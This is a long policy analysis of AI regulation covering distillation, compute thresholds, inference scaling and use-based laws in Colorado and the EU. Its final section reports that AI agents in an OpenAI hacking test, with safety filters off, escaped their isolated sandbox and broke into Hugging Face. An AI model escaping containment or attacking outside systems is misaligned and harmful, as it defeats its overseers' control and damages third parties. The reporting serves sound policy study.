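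In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can learn a lot from very few examples. They collected about 59,000 questions, had one of Google's Gemini models answer them, and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. Fine-tuning a version of Qwen2.5-32B on those 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a science test. OpenAI's o1-preview, released a few months earlier, scored lower in mathematics (44.6%) but higher in science (73.3%).

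Even if the chips had run at full rated speed, the fine-tuning would have used about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which means about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP for this model, or 140,000 times as much.

AIME has only 30 problems, so the student's gain is seven more correct answers. Nearly half of the 1,000 examples contained wrong solutions, and training on all 59,000 helped little more than training on the chosen 1,000. The examples therefore probably taught the student to reason at length with mathematics it already knew. This result is worrying if a base model has dangerous knowledge it can't yet use well, but it is weak evidence that a thousand examples could teach a model a dangerous subject from scratch.

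The choice of teacher matters too. Muennighoff and colleagues later made a better version, s1.1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they did so by replacing Gemini's reasoning with R1's. Current models score far higher than all of these, but the experiments are still useful because they show how the same base model performs with and without a teacher.

### What companies and agencies reported in 2026

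The newer evidence comes mostly from American companies that accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said they focused on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. In a letter to US senators, Anthropic attributed nearly 29 million more exchanges between April and June to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had counted five campaigns and almost 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba (Begeek, 2026, *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude*).

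Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Moonshot. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies and call distillation the core of those companies' AI development, rather than a supplement to it. They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

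None of this measures how much the student models gained. Exchange counts show a campaign's size, but nobody has published scores for, for example, Kimi-K3 trained with and without Claude's answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures also don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. The rising totals may partly reflect better detection. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it competes with these companies and cites their campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China.

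The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after the first R1 came out in January. The list must either refer partly to later versions of DeepSeek's models or contain errors.

Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely adopted technique and attributes the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Distillation is common, as he says, but that doesn't answer the claim that Alibaba used fake accounts. Whether the distillation was permitted hardly matters for a compute threshold, because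 the student model learns the same things and uses just as little training compute either way.

### Whose compute counts

A regulator could count only the compute used to train the student model, add the compute the teacher model used to generate examples, or also add the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek has published enough to estimate all three totals for its 32-billion-parameter student.

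The student's pretraining took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens (a guess) and the student saw each one three times, fine-tuning added about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth as much. DeepSeek spent 5,000 GPU-hours creating the examples. That is about 6 × 10^21 FLOP at the rate for V3's training, which DeepSeek put at 2.8 million GPU-hours, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 took V3's pretraining plus 142,000 GPU-hours of further training, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in all.

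The last column of the table uses invented figures for a more recent pair of teacher and student models. The teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the student took 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher has 200 billion active parameters. The teacher's answers come from 200 million exchanges, about as many as Anthropic reported in September, at an assumed 1,000 tokens each.

| What the total includes | R1 and its student | Invented recent pair |
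|---|---|---|
| Student's own training | 3.5 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Also the teacher's answers | 3.5 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Also the teacher's training | 7.0 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

Generating the teacher's answers adds almost nothing to a distilled model's total compute, even in a campaign of 200 million exchanges. Counting the teacher's training raises the total substantially only when the teacher is much bigger than the student. R1 and its student took about the same compute to train, and their combined total, including the compute used to generate the answers, is below every general threshold now in force.

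The laws treat these components as follows:

| Rule | Student's own training | Teacher's answers | Teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the Commission's guidelines | Counted | Counted unless the data is public | Not counted |
| California SB 53 | Counted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New York RAISE Act, original version | Counted | Not mentioned | Separate rule for models distilled from frontier models |
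| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Counted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

No law now in force would treat the student in the invented example as a frontier model or presume that it poses a systemic risk. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which can matter when a developer generates huge amounts of it but makes little difference to distillation on the scale that Anthropic describes. A student's developer would also struggle to calculate that compute when the data comes from another company's model, because the number of active parameters is usually secret.

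Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would cause worse problems. Suppose a company uses a frontier model to label a million emails as spam or not, then trains a tiny filter on the labels. The filter would be assigned the teacher's 3 × 10^26 FLOP and classified as a frontier model, as would every other student of the same teacher, however weak. A workable rule has to depend on whether the student acquired the teacher's general abilities, which can't be determined from a compute total.

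The same problem affects public claims about cost. NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. If DeepSeek bought ten billion tokens at an assumed $15 per million, they would add $150,000, or less than 3%, to the figure. The far larger omission would be the money the American companies spent building the teacher models.

### New York's distillation clause

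New York's legislators tried to cover distilled models based on their origin. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says the bill originally defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute to train, or one that a developer distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million in compute. JD Supra describes distillation as training a smaller model on a larger one, or on its output, to give it similar capabilities, wording that would probably have excluded a spam filter.

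Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that removed the clause, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Most of the amendments brought the law closer to California's. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier model only by its training compute, which it counts the same way as SB 53.

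The original clause would have covered fewer models than it seemed to. The bill imposed duties only on large developers, defined as those that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, so a company that had distilled one for $20 million and trained nothing else would have had no duties. The teacher also had to be a frontier model, so models distilled from R1 would not have counted, because R1's training compute was well below 10^26 operations. A company like Alibaba or Moonshot might have had duties if it had spent enough in total and distilled a large enough Claude model. Under the amended law, a company has no duties for a distilled model unless the student's own compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

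### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

DeepSeek made R1 by adding reinforcement learning and fine-tuning to V3's base model. In an earlier experiment, R1-Zero, it used reinforcement learning alone, which raised the score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. At rental prices, the chip time for both models and for producing the fine-tuning data cost $294,000, about 5% of the combined total with V3. Erben and colleagues reported a much larger share, 20%, for R1's post-training, although GPU-hours and FLOP are not quite the same measure.

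Returns like these changed how companies used their chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch AI explained that OpenAI could gain more by extending post-training on a smaller base model than by pretraining another very large one. Ranking the two models by training compute would therefore have placed the less capable one higher. If GPT-4.5 took roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-5 could have been on either side of the American threshold.

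Epoch AI expected this reversal to be temporary, and arithmetic supports that view. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 2. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 102 to 120, which a regulator would hardly notice. Another tenfold increase raises it to 300. Once reinforcement learning is a large share of the total, further growth in it noticeably raises the total again, if the law counts it, as the New York and California laws do. Compute totals are therefore most misleading early on, when a new method still uses little compute and its first gains are large.

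### Buying capability when a model runs

Whoever runs a model can improve its results after training by using more inference compute. The simplest way is to let it reason longer. R1 used about 8,800 tokens per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems and solved 61.8% of them. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, used about 700 and solved 24.7%.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured how a fixed model's performance changes when it reasons for longer. Whenever their s1 model was about to stop reasoning, they blocked the stop and added the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57% at about 7,300 tokens per problem, and had levelled off by the sixth time they did this. Blocking the stop too often sent the model into repetitive loops. The gain amounts to two more problems out of 30, so most of s1's improvement over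 its base model came from fine-tuning.

A user can also run the model many times and take the most common answer. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores on AIME 2024 for a single attempt and for a vote among 64:

| Model | One attempt | Vote among 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| R1's student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 52.7% |
| R1's student with 7 billion parameters | 55.5% | 83.3% |
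| R1's student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% |

With 64 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter student beats a single attempt by its teacher, which uses about five times as many parameters per token. The gains from distillation and inference compute therefore add up, and neither would use enough compute to bring such a small model anywhere near a threshold.

Voting works here because every AIME answer is a whole number, so a computer can compare answers easily. It is less useful for something like a laboratory protocol, where 64 attempts may give 64 different texts and nobody can tell which would work without trying them. Hacking is closer to mathematics in this respect, since an attacker knows when a break-in succeeds and needs only one success. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

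1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 2% of the time would then have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Those attempts would cost $16,800 at $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in AISI's hardest range. On a real network, defenders might notice the attempts long before the hundredth.

A third approach is to run many copies of a model as agents that divide up a task, use tools and check one another's work. Hackenburg and colleagues used a small version of this in their persuasion experiment, where one model wrote a dozen replies and another chose the best.

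More inference doesn't improve performance on every task. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) bases its conclusion on tests of 14 reasoning models at different reasoning lengths. DeepSeek's scores fit this pattern. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 math exam, about double V3's 39.2%, but on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it scored 30.1%, up only from 24.9%. Longer reasoning doesn't supply facts a model never learned, although a model with a search tool may be able to look them up. Biological risk may therefore depend more on what a model learned in training, and hacking risk more on how long the model can keep trying.

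### What inference does to a threshold

In 2024, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that SB 1047 was becoming outdated before it could become law, because the bill probably would not have covered OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

The philosopher Toby Ord worked out the consequences more fully in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), and they depend on when the extra inference happens. If it mostly happens after deployment, training thresholds stop working, because capability then depends on compute used after the law has classified the model. But high performance would also be expensive, so stolen or downloadable models would be less useful to people with few chips, and the first models to match human experts might cost too much to run widely.

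Companies can also use the extra inference during training. A developer can let a model reason at length, train it to reach the same answers quickly, and then repeat the process with the improved model. Ord considers the effects harder to predict, since this might merely continue the old growth in training or lead to rapid self-improvement. A compute threshold works better in this case because, under the Commission's general rule, the compute spent on the long reasoning counts toward the total.

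Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. The hundredfold figure is illustrative, and the best evidence for it is indirect. The gap between GPT-4o and o1-high on GPQA Diamond was equivalent to about a 260-fold increase in compute, but it came from both post-training and longer reasoning.

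Lawmakers can't solve the problem by adding inference compute to the training total. At two operations per active parameter per token, an average R1 answer in the competition test took about 6.5 × 10^14 FLOP, and 64 attempts at one problem would take about 4 × 10^16, less than a billionth of 10^26. A chatbot that gave a billion such answers a day would pass 10^26 in about five months, even if every answer were harmless. The total would therefore measure how much people use a model, and a single dangerous use would barely change it.

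Regulators could monitor inference directly instead. Barnett (2026, *The Closing Window*) points out that if a model becomes dangerous only with a huge amount of inference, it may need a large cluster of chips, which governments could already be monitoring. But Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 chips or more can run on a few. Monitoring large clusters might therefore catch someone running thousands of agents at once, but would miss someone running one model for a week.

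Cloud companies are better placed to monitor individual users. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that fifteen rest on existing commercial technology. None is adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards built into a model.

### Is a strong base model still necessary?

Defenders of thresholds can reply that post-training and inference only bring out capabilities a model gained in pretraining. DeepSeek's results support this. When it tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, because longer answers just became repetitive. The method began to work at 32 billion parameters. Repeated attempts have a similar limit. R1 solved 90% of the 30 AIME problems at least once in 64 attempts, but it never solved the other three.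 If every problem had been equally hard for R1, it would almost certainly have solved them all in that many attempts.

Distillation weakens this reply but doesn't refute it. DeepSeek later applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which reached 22.3% on AIME 2024. A distilled model of the same size, built on a newer generation of that mathematics model, scored 55.5%. A small model can therefore reach a level that reinforcement learning alone did not give it, as long as a stronger model exists and the small model's developer can query it. The size of the base model still matters, since the models distilled from R1 scored between 33.8% and 65.2% on GPQA Diamond, roughly in order of size.

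Even where the reply is right, it doesn't justify the current thresholds, because the base models that proved strong enough in early 2025, V3 and Qwen2.5-32B, were both trained with compute well below the European and American thresholds.

The distillation results support the claim that new capabilities appear first in large models. The models distilled from R1 scored below it on every test in DeepSeek's comparison, and on AIME s1 scored slightly below the Gemini model it was distilled from. DeepSeek concludes that advancing beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A compute threshold could therefore cover a large model but not the smaller models distilled from it.

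How quickly a distilled model catches up with its teacher may depend less on algorithmic progress than on access to the teacher. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, which may help explain why its GLM-5.2 was months behind closed models in hacking rather than further back. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

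## How laws classify AI by its use, and the argument for doing so

Under a law that classifies AI by its use, a system's classification depends on the kind of decision it helps to make and whom that decision affects. Distilling a stronger model can keep a compute total low, but it doesn't change that classification. Colorado's SB 24-205 is the fullest American example of such a law, although the state never put it into practice.

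### Colorado's 2024 law, step by step

A landlord might use software to score apartment applicants. Under SB 24-205, as the Colorado General Assembly passed it, the landlord would first ask whether the decision about an applicant is consequential. A consequential decision is one that affects whether a Colorado resident gets something in one of eight areas, or what it costs them: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Rejecting an applicant would count, as would charging one a much higher rent.

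The landlord would then ask whether the software is a substantial factor in the decision. It is if an AI system generated the score, and the score assists in making the decision and can alter the outcome. If the landlord reads the score alongside a credit report and a reference, and a low score could change the decision, the software is still a high-risk system.

The law exempts systems meant for narrow procedural tasks. It also lists 18 kinds of technology, including calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters and some chatbots, that are not high-risk unless they are a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The list changes very little, because a tool that isn't a substantial factor in such a decision wouldn't be high-risk anyway.

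Both the software company (the developer) and the landlord (the deployer) would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. The developer's duty covered only the intended and contracted uses of its product. The developer had to tell the landlord what kind of data it had trained the system on, what limitations it knew of and how it had tested for discrimination. If it learned that the system had probably discriminated against people, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

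The law required more of the landlord, who had to maintain a risk management program and complete a yearly impact assessment describing the system's purpose and "deployment context". The landlord also had to tell applicants about the system before deciding. Rejected applicants would get the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

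A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the program and the assessment if it met certain conditions, such as not training the system on its own data. Under the signed act of the Colorado General Assembly, only the attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected tenant could not sue under it.

### Repeal before anyone enforced it

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill "with reservations" and warned of a complex compliance regime, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Attempts to amend it in 2025 failed, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group. However, the start date moved from February to June 30, 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes.

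Before that date, the AI company xAI challenged the law in federal court on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. On April 27, 2026, a magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14.

Neither law is operating in early December 2026. Colorado's SB 26-189 and the repeal of the old provisions both take effect on January 1, 2027. On a literal reading, this leaves the 2024 duties on the books for the second half of 2026, but the attorney general has said that he would not enforce them. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the 2024 law as never implemented. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law's effective date.

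The new law keeps the idea of a consequential decision but asks much less of companies:

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Part the system must play | Assists in the decision and could alter the outcome | More than a minimal factor, and affects the outcome |
| Areas covered | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
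| Impact assessment | Yearly | None |
| After a refusal | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal to a human if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Small deployers | Exempt from some duties | No exemption for size |

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) highlights the loss of the duty to prevent discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) highlights the loss of impact assessments. Discrimination remains illegal under older Colorado statutes, and SB 26-189 provides that using automated technology is no defense. But from 2027, classifying a system by its use will mainly trigger requirements to provide notices and explanations. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would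 need another 0.4 of an employee.

### Europe's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold for general-purpose models and classifies AI by its use. It lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. It also treats AI as high-risk when the AI is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices.

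Several of these areas have no equivalent in Colorado's law. A system that controls a city's water supply makes no decisions about individual people, so it would not be high-risk under SB 24-205, but it can be high-risk in Europe. The European duties also fall more heavily on the developer, which must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it.

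The European list has exceptions much like Colorado's, for narrow procedural tasks and for preparatory work that doesn't materially influence a decision. The exceptions don't cover listed systems that profile individuals, so software that scores job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing those for the eight areas to December 2027 at the latest. Goodwin reports that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act.

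### A hiring classifier and a drafting assistant

Suppose an employer uses two AI systems. One is a classifier with 100 million parameters that scores résumés. Its developer trained it on 200,000 past applications of 1,000 tokens each and went through them three times, which makes 600 million tokens. By the usual formula, that took:

6 × (1 × 10^8) × (6 × 10^8) ≈ 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP

A single Nvidia A100 could do this in about 20 minutes at its rated speed. The other system is a general model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 800 million times as much. The employer uses it only to draft job advertisements and to word rejection letters politely after a recruiter has made the decision.

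| Rule | Hiring classifier | General model used for drafting |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (compute) | Not covered | Frontier model |
| EU threshold for systemic risk (compute) | Not covered | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (use) | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (use) | Covered | Not covered |
| EU list of high-risk uses | High-risk | Not high-risk |

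The compute rules cover only the general model, while the use-based rules cover only the classifier. SB 26-189 explicitly excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarize, translate, draft or organize information for human review.

A model's use-based classification can also change quickly, without any change to its parameters. If a recruiter pastes ten résumés into the general model and asks which candidates to interview, the model becomes a substantial factor in a hiring decision. The compute rules would treat the model the same before and after, and would put every duty on its developer. SB 24-205 would have put most of the duties on the employer.

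### The case for context

Governor Newsom relied on this difference when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that the bill would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He added that smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous, so focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

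Newsom's complaint about basic functions is fair if the harm comes from the function, since a drafting assistant has little opportunity to discriminate, whatever its size. But SB 1047 was about weapons and cyberattacks, and a developer would have written one safety protocol for a model, not one for each use its customers made of it. The point about small, specialized models shows a weakness of compute thresholds, but it doesn't show that context would do better. A small model that designs viruses would also fall outside a list of consequential decisions. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has a compute threshold and no condition about use.

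The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They start from the fact that the same output can be harmless or harmful. The same persuasive email asking customers to click on a link can be marketing if the link leads to a shop, or phishing if it leads to a fake bank. The model receives only the request, and a criminal has no reason to mention the fake bank in it.

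If a model doesn't have the facts that make an output harmful, better training won't enable it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer could make the model refuse to write any persuasive email, but this would mostly block honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse belong mainly where the missing facts are available. For example, an email provider can check where a link goes and block known phishing sites.

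This argument is strongest for requests with many innocent explanations, such as writing an email or summarizing a résumé. It is weaker for requests that hardly any honest user would make, and whether it extends to catastrophic harm is a separate question. It also applies only to the information available to the model. The company running the model can look across thousands of conversations, which is how Anthropic found the accounts it accuses of distilling Claude. But even the company wouldn't know whether an employer had followed the model's advice about a candidate. The employer usually has the facts that matter for decisions about individuals.

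### A health score that measured the wrong thing

The best-known measured case of discrimination by a modest system supports the argument about context but also complicates it. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex health needs. The algorithm used insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and patients with the highest predicted costs qualified automatically.

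*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital with the patients' medical records. At the score that qualified patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help. Without this gap, 46.5% of the patients who qualified automatically would have been Black, up from 17.7%.

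The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But American health care spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Using the scores to plan a hospital's budget would have done Black patients little harm, but using them to decide who needed help shut many of them out. Neither measuring the model's size nor testing how well it predicted costs would have revealed this.

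The remedy complicates the argument for classifying AI by use, because it was a change to the model. When the researchers had the model predict a mixture of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%. They needed to know the use to find the problem, but they could then measure it and largely remove it before anyone deployed the new version. Safety was a property of the model for that particular use, which is roughly what an impact assessment is supposed to establish.

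This single case shows that a system can cause serious unfairness with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach any threshold, but it can't show how common such bias is.

Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, would do little about this example because the hospital is a covered entity under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. SB 26-189 exempts such entities from nearly all its duties except in employment decisions. A Colorado hospital would only have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. Its use of the score would be just as consequential, so the gap comes from the exemption, not from classifying by use.

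### How many people a system affects

The damage a system does also depends on how widely people use it. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an industry estimate that health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of the people it scores, an employer with 500 applicants would wrongly turn away 10 of them. If the developer sold the same tool to 1,000 such employers, with no change to the model, they would wrongly turn away 10,000 applicants.

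Wide adoption can also concentrate the harm on fewer people. Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, and each employer's tool has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten tools reject them is one in ten billion. If all ten employers use the same tool with the same criteria, the chance could be as high as 10%. The average number of wrongful rejections is the same in both cases, but with a shared tool they may all fall on the same people. Bommasani and colleagues examined this effect in *Picking on the Same Person?* (2022) and call it outcome homogenization.

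Colorado's legislators took little account of how many people a tool affects. They defined a consequential decision by its effect on the person concerned, so a tool that scores five applicants meets the same definition as one that scores five million. The exemption in the 2024 law depended on how many people a company employed, but a staffing agency with 40 employees can screen tens of thousands of applicants. Some other laws use the number of users as a criterion.

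### Who decides whether a use counts?

A use-based law covers a system only if the system plays a large enough part in a decision, and companies usually judge that for themselves. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but only if the tools substantially assist or replace human discretion. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. It could not determine how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer might have used no such tool or might have decided that its recruiters kept enough discretion.

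Colorado's new test may be harder to apply than its old one. Under SB 24-205, a score met the test if it could have altered the outcome. Under SB 26-189, the score must affect the outcome, so the answer depends on what the recruiter would have done without it. Employers don't normally record that, and recruiters may not know.

Colorado's attorney general is trying to define "material influence" by rule. The office published draft rules in August 2026 and must adopt final ones before January 1, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Law Week Colorado's *Colorado AG issues notice of public hearing on AI, chatbots* reports that the office proposed two possible standards. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* describes a presumption that depends partly on whether the tool's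 output is consistent with the final decision. An employer who reads the tool's ranking and then picks one of its highest-placed candidates would be presumed to have let the ranking influence the decision.

This would be much easier to enforce, but a good recruiter and a good tool will often prefer the same candidate, so the presumption could cover a tool that made no difference to the decision. That error seems tolerable when the consequence is a letter of explanation, but it would be harder to defend if the consequence were a ban on the tool.

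Business groups want a narrower test. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked for a presumption that the law does not cover general-purpose tools if a human keeps full authority over the decision, even when that person refers to the tool's output. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce (Crenshaw, 2026) argued that several provisions of the October draft go beyond the statute and asked the attorney general to narrow the presumption. EPIC and two other advocacy groups urged stronger rules.

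California will apply a different test from the same day. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, its rules on automated decisions cover a system only if a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if they understand the output, consider it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. If a recruiter studies a tool's ranked list carefully and sometimes overrules it, the tool would therefore fall outside California's rules, but Colorado's would probably still cover it. Regulators can disagree about whether the same tool has a regulated use at all, whereas their measurements of training compute may differ by 30%.

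### Models with no particular use

The developer of a hiring classifier knows what its customers will do with it, but the developer of a general model can't list its uses in advance because customers keep finding new ones. Legislators have mostly dealt with this by classifying systems by the use the developer intended, which lets the developer influence the classification.

SB 26-189 excludes a conversational system that gives consumers information, recommendations or other content if no person has marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its content in them. Most developers can easily write such a policy. The outcome is less clear when a recruiter ignores the policy. The recruiter is also "a person" who intends the use, so the exclusion may no longer apply and the employer may have the usual duties. But a court that considered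 only the developer's intention could find that the exclusion still applies, and the law would then not cover the ranking of ten résumés.

The AI Act deals with this case more directly. A company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the duties of its provider. This makes the company that chose the new use responsible for it. But a small employer that turns a chatbot into a résumé screener is unlikely to know that it now has an AI developer's duties, and even less likely to be able to meet them, because it can't access the training data whose quality it is supposed to check.

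Under Colorado's SB 26-189, a developer is liable for a discriminatory decision only if the customer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or contracted for. A company that makes a component doesn't count as a developer if someone builds the component into a covered system without the company's actual knowledge. This rule avoids unfairly blaming companies for uses they didn't know about, but it also gives them a reason not to find out how their components are used.

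Many AI products involve several companies. For example, one company might train a general model, another might adapt it for recruiting and sell it as software, and an employer might use that software to reject an applicant. The draft rules would extend duties to the company that adapts the model, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). That company knows the product's purpose but may know little about how the underlying model behaves or why.

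The employer knows still less, yet it has to explain the decision to the applicant. The statute requires the employer to pass on only the details about the system that the developer provided. But Fisher Phillips reports that under the draft rules, an employer that can't explain how the AI influenced the decision would not have met its disclosure duty. An employer could buy only from vendors that supply this information, but SB 26-189 lets developers withhold trade secrets as long as they tell the employer they have done so.

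## Catastrophic risk that arises before or outside any particular use

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers developing and storing a frontier model as well as using or deploying one, whereas rules for hiring software apply once someone uses the software on applicants. At some of the stages SB 53 covers, nobody has declared a use that a regulator could classify, and at others the declared use reveals little about the danger.

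### Training

During training, a developer's only purpose is to make a model. Colorado's laws depend on a decision about a person, and the EU's list depends on a field of use, but a half-trained model doesn't have either yet.

Risk during training mattered little while models in training only predicted text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, which can include running code on the developer's computers, and it may attempt them in ways nobody intended. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI described incidents from training in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Their investigation did not cover those incidents.

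California's SB 53 may not cover some accidents that happen during training. The law makes a company a frontier developer once it starts training a model intending to use more than 10^26 FLOP, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that amount. A company 40% of the way through a planned run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP has used only 8 × 10^25. On a literal reading, it is a frontier developer with no frontier model, so an accident with the partly trained model would not count as a critical safety incident. The legislature probably didn't want that result, since it listed development as a source of catastrophic risk, and a court might read the definition more broadly.

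### Testing, and the attack on Hugging Face

Testing is meant to find out what a model can do before anyone relies on it, but testers often need the model in its most dangerous form. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that in July 2026, to measure how good its models were at hacking, OpenAI switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks.

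OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises from the ExploitGym benchmark. The agents were copies of several models, including the already public GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI had confined them to an isolated environment, but some got out to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test.

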